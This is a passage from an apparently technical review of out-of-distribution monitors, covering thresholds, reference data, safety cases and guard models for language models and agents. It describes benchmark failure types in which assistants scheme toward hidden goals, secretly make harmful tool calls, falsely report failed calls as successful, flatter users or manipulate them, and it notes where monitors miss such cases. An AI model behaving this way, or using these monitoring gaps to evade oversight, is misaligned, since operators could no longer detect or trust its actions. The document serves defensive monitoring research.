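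#### What the guarantee assumes

The test assumes that the robot can measure the cost after every attempt, that the attempts are independent draws from the new conditions, and that the developer has a valid bound from training. It also counts failures only after they happen, which is acceptable when a robot drops a mug but not when an aircraft misses a runway. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the cost in advance, but the monitor would then depend on those predictions staying accurate after the shift.

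The test also works on whole batches, and its developers leave a version for continuous monitoring to future work. An operator who runs it every day needs to correct for repeated testing, as with any other test.

Farid and colleagues' detector limits how often a harmless situation sets off an alarm to at most 5%. They incorrectly describe this limit as the probability of a mistake when the detector declares a harmful shift. If only one deployment in 100 involves a harmful shift and the detector catches all of them, a 5% false-positive rate would make about five out of six alarms false.

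### Reference samples that are wrong or out of date

A monitor can also fail because of its reference data. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in their runway collection lay within the specified approach path. They removed the rest before training because the monitor would otherwise have learned to treat conditions outside the specification as normal.

Even a small share of unwanted inputs in the reference sample can raise the monitor's threshold. Suppose 2% of the reference images show fog, and these images have the highest scores. If the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of the sample, the monitor will fail to flag about half of all foggy images.

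A clean reference sample also goes out of date. An operator who keeps the original sample will get alarms every week after a permanent, harmless change such as a new camera. Replacing the sample each week with the latest inputs stops those alarms but can hide a slow drift. Suppose the average of some measurement rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week. Comparing this week's 1,000 inputs with last week's gives a signal of 0.45 standard errors, which a test at the 5% level detects about 12% of the time. After a year the average has moved by about one standard deviation. Comparing new inputs with the original sample would give a signal of 4.5 standard errors after ten weeks. Keeping both references lets an operator tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

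#### Thresholds in new conditions

Thresholds can fail even when the detector still ranks inputs well. Suppose scores on ordinary inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the operator flags only the top 0.1%. If a harmless change raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to about 0.5%. At a million inputs a day, false alarms rise from 1,000 to roughly 4,800.

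The runway experiment may show this effect. The OOD monitor checks that each of four image properties falls between a lower and an upper limit learned from the training images. If each limit excludes 1% of those images, as in Dario and colleagues' example, at most 8% of them can fall outside. On images of other runways, the monitor rejected 19%. Some of these may deserve rejection, because the test set still contained images from outside the approach path. But a test on new runways is a better guide to the false-alarm rate than the training images. Farid and colleagues found that the two OOD scores also produced more false positives than intended, even in new environments from the training distribution.

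An operator can reset the threshold with fresh data from each site, if someone checks that the data are normal. Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to reset the threshold for their six new kinds of image, because a deployed system often has no labelled data from new conditions.

All of these calculations assume that nobody is trying to deceive the monitor; deliberately chosen inputs can defeat OOD detectors.

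### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can do something safer than follow the model. A drone might switch to a cautious controller or land, but a car that stops on a motorway may create a new danger, and a landing aircraft cannot stop in midair.

In the runway results, 24% of the images rejected with all three monitors were errors. Rejecting them therefore reduces total harm only if using the fallback once does less than 24% as much harm as one undetected error. Handing control to a pilot who is already watching the runway might meet that condition, but a sudden handover to one who is busy with something else might not.

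The timing of the rejections also matters. If they are scattered, the system can use the runway's position from the images just before and after, but it can't do this if they all come during ten minutes of fog. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their figures don't show how the rejections were spread over time. They argue that heavy rejection of corrupted images is acceptable because the conditions that cause them are rare, but that depends on having another way to land when those conditions occur.

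### Monitors as part of a safety case

These weaknesses are a reason not to rely on an OOD monitor alone, but it can still support a wider safety argument. In their review of safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues make the monitor part of a safety case, the documented evidence and structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to avoid them. Independent testers then check the trained model against those requirements, using data the developers did not have.

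This evidence applies only under the operating conditions that the developers assumed. Testing a runway detector in clear daylight, for example, does not show that it works in fog. The monitor is meant to check whether the assumptions still hold and record when they do not, so that engineers can revise the safety case. Claiming that a monitor does this is more modest, and easier to support with evidence, than claiming that it catches the model's mistakes.

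Different monitors can check different assumptions. A rule such as "the aircraft is within three nautical miles of the runway" needs no neural network, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors built from such rules. An OOD detector covers conditions that are hard to write down as rules. Rules and OOD detectors overlap less as systems become more autonomous. Hodge and colleagues point out that for a vehicle meant to drive anywhere, the specified domain is the whole real world, so no situation lies outside it. A domain rule then cannot reject anything, and developers have to rely on other evidence about what the model has learned.

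Hodge and colleagues also want developers to decide before deployment how to respond to alarms. The plan should state what the system does immediately, how engineers assess the alarm's importance and how they correct the underlying problem. For the hourly tests above, the plan would also need to state how many false alarms the operator can handle and how long a delay is safe.

#### What NIST says about monitoring

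Official guidance does not yet include such numbers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects views from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 publications. It sets no requirements and did not test any monitors. The report focuses mainly on generative AI, but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider its findings relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

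They treat monitoring after release as necessary, because tests beforehand cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. They also report that trusted standards for doing it are missing. Several of the gaps they list match the failures above:

- Participants wanted agreed performance baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone has to act.
- Detecting drift is difficult, and correct answers to compare a system's outputs with are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, an operator cannot run a test for harmful shift.
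- There is no agreement on how often to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"
- Participants were unsure what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly, and who is responsible for acting on it.

These are workshop participants' opinions, so they do not show how common each problem is. But the participants came from federal agencies, companies and universities, and they raised the same practical questions that the runway and robot experiments do not answer. Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring methods depend heavily on the use, which makes a single standard threshold unlikely. A false-alarm rate that suits a photo-sorting service could be far too high for a landing aircraft, so each operator has to justify a limit for its own system and fallback.

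## Does out-of-distribution detection help to monitor language models?

A monitor for a language model needs a reference sample, but it is not obvious what that sample should contain. The model's own training data are a poor choice. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that these data are often proprietary, that they are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and that training in several phases makes the reference distribution ambiguous. Data collected from the web also contain many insults, scams and pieces of faulty code, so a text can resemble the training data and still be unacceptable.

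Researchers therefore use a narrower reference. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) counts a text as OOD if it differs from the deployment reference, even if the model saw similar text in pretraining. For a toxicity monitor, that reference is a set of non-toxic conversations.

The reference data can also be the training data of a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. An OOD detector can then flag conversations unlike any in the guard's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures an input's distance to both the safe and the unsafe training examples and flags it if it is far from both. The detector therefore doesn't flag familiar kinds of harmful requests, which the guard has to catch. A detector that uses only safe examples as its reference should flag those requests too.

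### Scoring a conversation

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token y_l, given the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σ_l log p(y_l | earlier tokens) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, as if each token had been a random choice among 2.8 equally likely ones. Higher perplexity means more unusual text.

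Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. If every token in a 200-token conversation has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Replacing ten of them with very surprising tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity only to 5.3, while replacing a hundred with mildly surprising tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, raises it to 8.9.

Perplexity is a likelihood score, so it can fail in the same way as the density models that assigned high likelihood to house numbers. Hofmann and colleagues tested a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles. When they gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the perplexity of its summaries separated these from familiar articles with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance of the input reached 0.69. Their own method, which learns how much weight to give each token instead of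 averaging them, reached 0.97. In translation, perplexity did about as well as Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has far fewer correct translations than an article has acceptable summaries.

Mahalanobis distance works on a language model's activations much as it does on image features, but the model produces one list of activations per token, so the developer has to average the lists or choose one. The last token's list is a natural choice because it can depend on the whole conversation.

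### The MOOD benchmark

Commercial guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because their developers have trained them on vast collections of known ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution").

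The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection, and a language model wrote the responses with varying levels of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each response was, and Feng and colleagues used the scores to label conversations safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of this set:

- **Jailbreaks:** the prompt disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
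- **Missing tools:** the assistant claims that a function call worked when it returned an error, or pretends to have a tool that does not exist.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant makes a harmful function call, such as emailing the user's data to someone, and does not mention it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning pursues a hidden, harmful goal.
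- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

The first four have unusual prompts, while the last three have unusual responses to ordinary prompts from the same source as the training data. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each failure's defining property in samples of the data. It found the property in at least 93% of each test sample and at most 8% of the training samples. They attribute most of the training matches to the model's mistakes.

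Each monitor's threshold lets it flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22. Feng and colleagues then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags. They tested four types of detector:

- an ensemble of five guards, which uses the highest of their five scores
- the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations
- the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-token activations from those of safe training conversations
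- a general instruction-following model, which they asked to rate how acceptable a conversation was and how certain it was of that rating

They combined the guard with a detector by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

λ was set to the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so no examples of the new failures were needed to choose it.

#### Results by failure type

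These are the recall figures for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
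| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise in recall from 39% to 45%, but their average includes the familiar kinds of harm, which the guard already catches 91% of the time. For the seven new failures alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%. This gain is slightly larger, but the best monitor still misses about three in five of these conversations.

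The detectors help most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with deceptive function calls or insecure code. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's weakness to the averaging problem described above, since only a few tokens in a deceptive function call are unusual. Code and function calls also contain a lot of repetitive, predictable text, which may be why adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use. The way the scores are combined may also hurt, because if the guard rates a conversation as very likely to be safe, a high OOD score may not push the total over the threshold.

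The other two detector types did worse. The ensemble averaged 37.1%, slightly below the single guard, because its five members gave very similar scores. The instruction-following model's ratings alone reached 18.2%, but adding its uncertainty rating to the guard raised the average to 41.2%.

The benefit of Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on which activations the developer uses. The average was 44.8% with activations from the guard's last token, 39.3% with the guard's activations averaged over all tokens, and 39.4% with activations from the last token of the original pretrained model. The latter two are barely above the guard alone. Feng and colleagues made this comparison on the same test failures as their main results, so the 44.8% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

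#### A guard model 20 times larger

Feng and colleagues also claim that adding detectors can help more than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters. Their evidence is that, among Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

Scheming accounts for this small lead. The small guard caught 35.8% of scheming conversations even without detectors, while the large one caught only 24.8%. The large guard does slightly better on the other six failures, at 29.1% compared with 27.6%.

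The result also does not hold for Gemma. The two-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding both detectors to the larger guard raised its average by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. Still, matching a 32-billion-parameter model on Qwen is useful, because a small guard with detectors takes much less compute to run.

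### False alarms on harmless conversations

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard's perfect score might only mean that it classifies all Swahili text as safe.

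A little unfamiliar but harmless traffic can cancel most of the benefit of adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard. If 1% of safe conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the combination flags about 2% of all safe conversations instead of 1%. Lowering the guard's own threshold until it alone flags that many would raise its average recall to 44.1%, almost the same as the combination's 44.8%. Perplexity offers a better tradeoff in this example, because adding it raises the overall false-positive rate only to 1.1%.

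Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check unfamiliar inputs and add the harmless ones to the reference data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This is a large improvement for so few examples, but a public chatbot will receive many other kinds of harmless, unfamiliar input.

The gain from OOD detection also shrinks at stricter thresholds. When only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations trigger an alarm, the guard alone averages 33.7%, and adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both raises the average to between 34.9% and 36.0%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises it from 44.1% to 56.3%. But a large service would usually need a threshold stricter than 1% to keep false alarms manageable.

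### Bad behaviour in ordinary contexts

The three sets with ordinary prompts test whether a detector can flag bad behaviour when the user's request is not unusual. Adding both detectors raised average recall on these sets from 57% to 67%.

However, these harmful responses often look unusual too. The sycophantic ones are full of extravagant praise. The scheming ones include a long written plan before the answer, and the benchmark has no harmless conversations with similar plans, so a detector could be reacting to the format. A lie that looks ordinary is harder to catch. In one of the missing-tools examples, the assistant says it has created a playlist just after the function returned an error, a response that would be normal if the call had worked.

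In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied a case where the questions themselves are ordinary. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They trained their detectors only on easy questions with the first group of names, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups.

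No detector worked for every model and task. Mahalanobis distance on the activations detected the faulty mode with an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks but close to chance on judging sentiment (0.53) and comparing city populations (0.49).

The detectors also worked about as well when the answer was right as when it was wrong. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.83 when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 0.79 when it did not. The detector was probably responding to the names or to the different way of reaching an answer. That could help to spot a hidden trigger, but it would not help to catch an ordinary mistake.

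### Is OOD detection a crucial component?

The results of Feng and colleagues support adding OOD detection to a guard, at least where operators can review the extra false alarms. Their conclusion that it should be a "crucial" component of monitoring is too strong, because the detectors miss most of the new failures and barely change detection of three of the seven kinds.

Training the guard on a wider range of failures is a strong alternative to adding detectors. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guards on six of the seven failures and tested each on the one left out. Average recall on the left-out failure was 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard with both detectors. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, since training on one kind of deceptive function call helps the guard catch the other. But recall on scheming also rose, to 82% compared with 51% for the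 original guard with detectors. The guard with detectors did better on jailbreaks, at 70% compared with 61%, and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling behaviour. A developer could use both approaches, but the experiments do not show how much detectors add to a guard with broader training.

Other work confirms that safety classifiers can fail on new data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data but only 0.448 on the test set of a safety competition. Asking two simpler questions worked better: whether the user's request was harmful, and whether the model refused it. The final system, which added several judgements by language models, scored 0.66. This approach relies on knowing what makes a response unsafe, so it doesn't need to measure novelty, but it can miss failures such as a deceptive answer to a harmless request.

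### Scores that rank harmful text as normal

Saghir's experiments show that a distance score can do worse than chance even when its features are useful. The experiments used nine features that describe how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. On hate speech, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these features, but the distance from non-hateful text reached only 0.444, where chance is 0.5.

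The centre of the hateful texts was farther from the reference mean, but the texts were more tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference mean with a spread of 9, and hateful texts have a centre at a squared distance of 1 and a spread of 6. The average squared distance is then 9 for normal texts and 7 for hateful texts, so the hateful texts seem more normal.

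The same reversal appeared with ironic tweets (AUROC 0.435), but not with spam or jailbreaks. Saghir found no other clear reversal in ten further evaluations. A developer still needs some labelled examples to find out whether the reversal affects a particular use.

Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. One score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Length is a less likely explanation for the gains in MOOD because its training and test conversations overlap considerably in length, though Feng and colleagues did not match conversations by length.

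### Monitoring a guard's scores over time

A batch test can check whether the inputs to a safety classifier have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of shifts without a false alarm on a matching stream that had not changed. With windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

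This was a fairly easy test, because the reference inputs were harmless and the shifted inputs were mostly harmful. The monitor could succeed by detecting a rise in harmful prompts, even if the guard had not become less accurate. On a realistic mixture of traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

Leong also tried to correct the guard's outputs after an alarm by estimating a density ratio from the guard's activations. The density chasm appeared again for three of the four classifiers. The two samples were perfectly separable, and every estimated weight fell to the lowest value allowed, so the weights did not distinguish between inputs. Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions helped on the only kind of shift for which Leong checked the correction.

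### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling tools. Its monitor has to judge the whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory. *TraceAegis* (2025) identifies user instructions and tool responses as the two main sources of anomalies, so a reference sample made only of user prompts would leave out the tool responses.

A trajectory can look abnormal even when each step looks normal. *TrajAD* (2026) gives the examples of an agent stuck in a loop and one that repeats unnecessary actions. If an agent searches for the same file 20 times, each search looks ordinary on its own. A detector that averages over steps may miss the repetition, just as a density score misses a group anomaly.

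Evidence from agents so far favours specialised detectors. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that standard anomaly detectors, including similarity searches on general-purpose embeddings, were ineffective at recognising flawed trajectories. It proposes a network that considers the order of the steps and compares them with the task. *TrajAD* reports that general-purpose language models also struggled, while a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on normal and anomalous trajectories did better. Both papers introduce their own detectors, and a detector trained on known anomalies may not recognise new ones, which MOOD set out to test.

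A reference sample from one agent may also be unsuitable for another. *MAADBench* (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents on the same puzzles with different underlying language models, and found that each model had its own pattern of anomalies. An operator who replaces the model should therefore collect new reference trajectories and recheck the false-positive rate, even if the users and tools stay the same.
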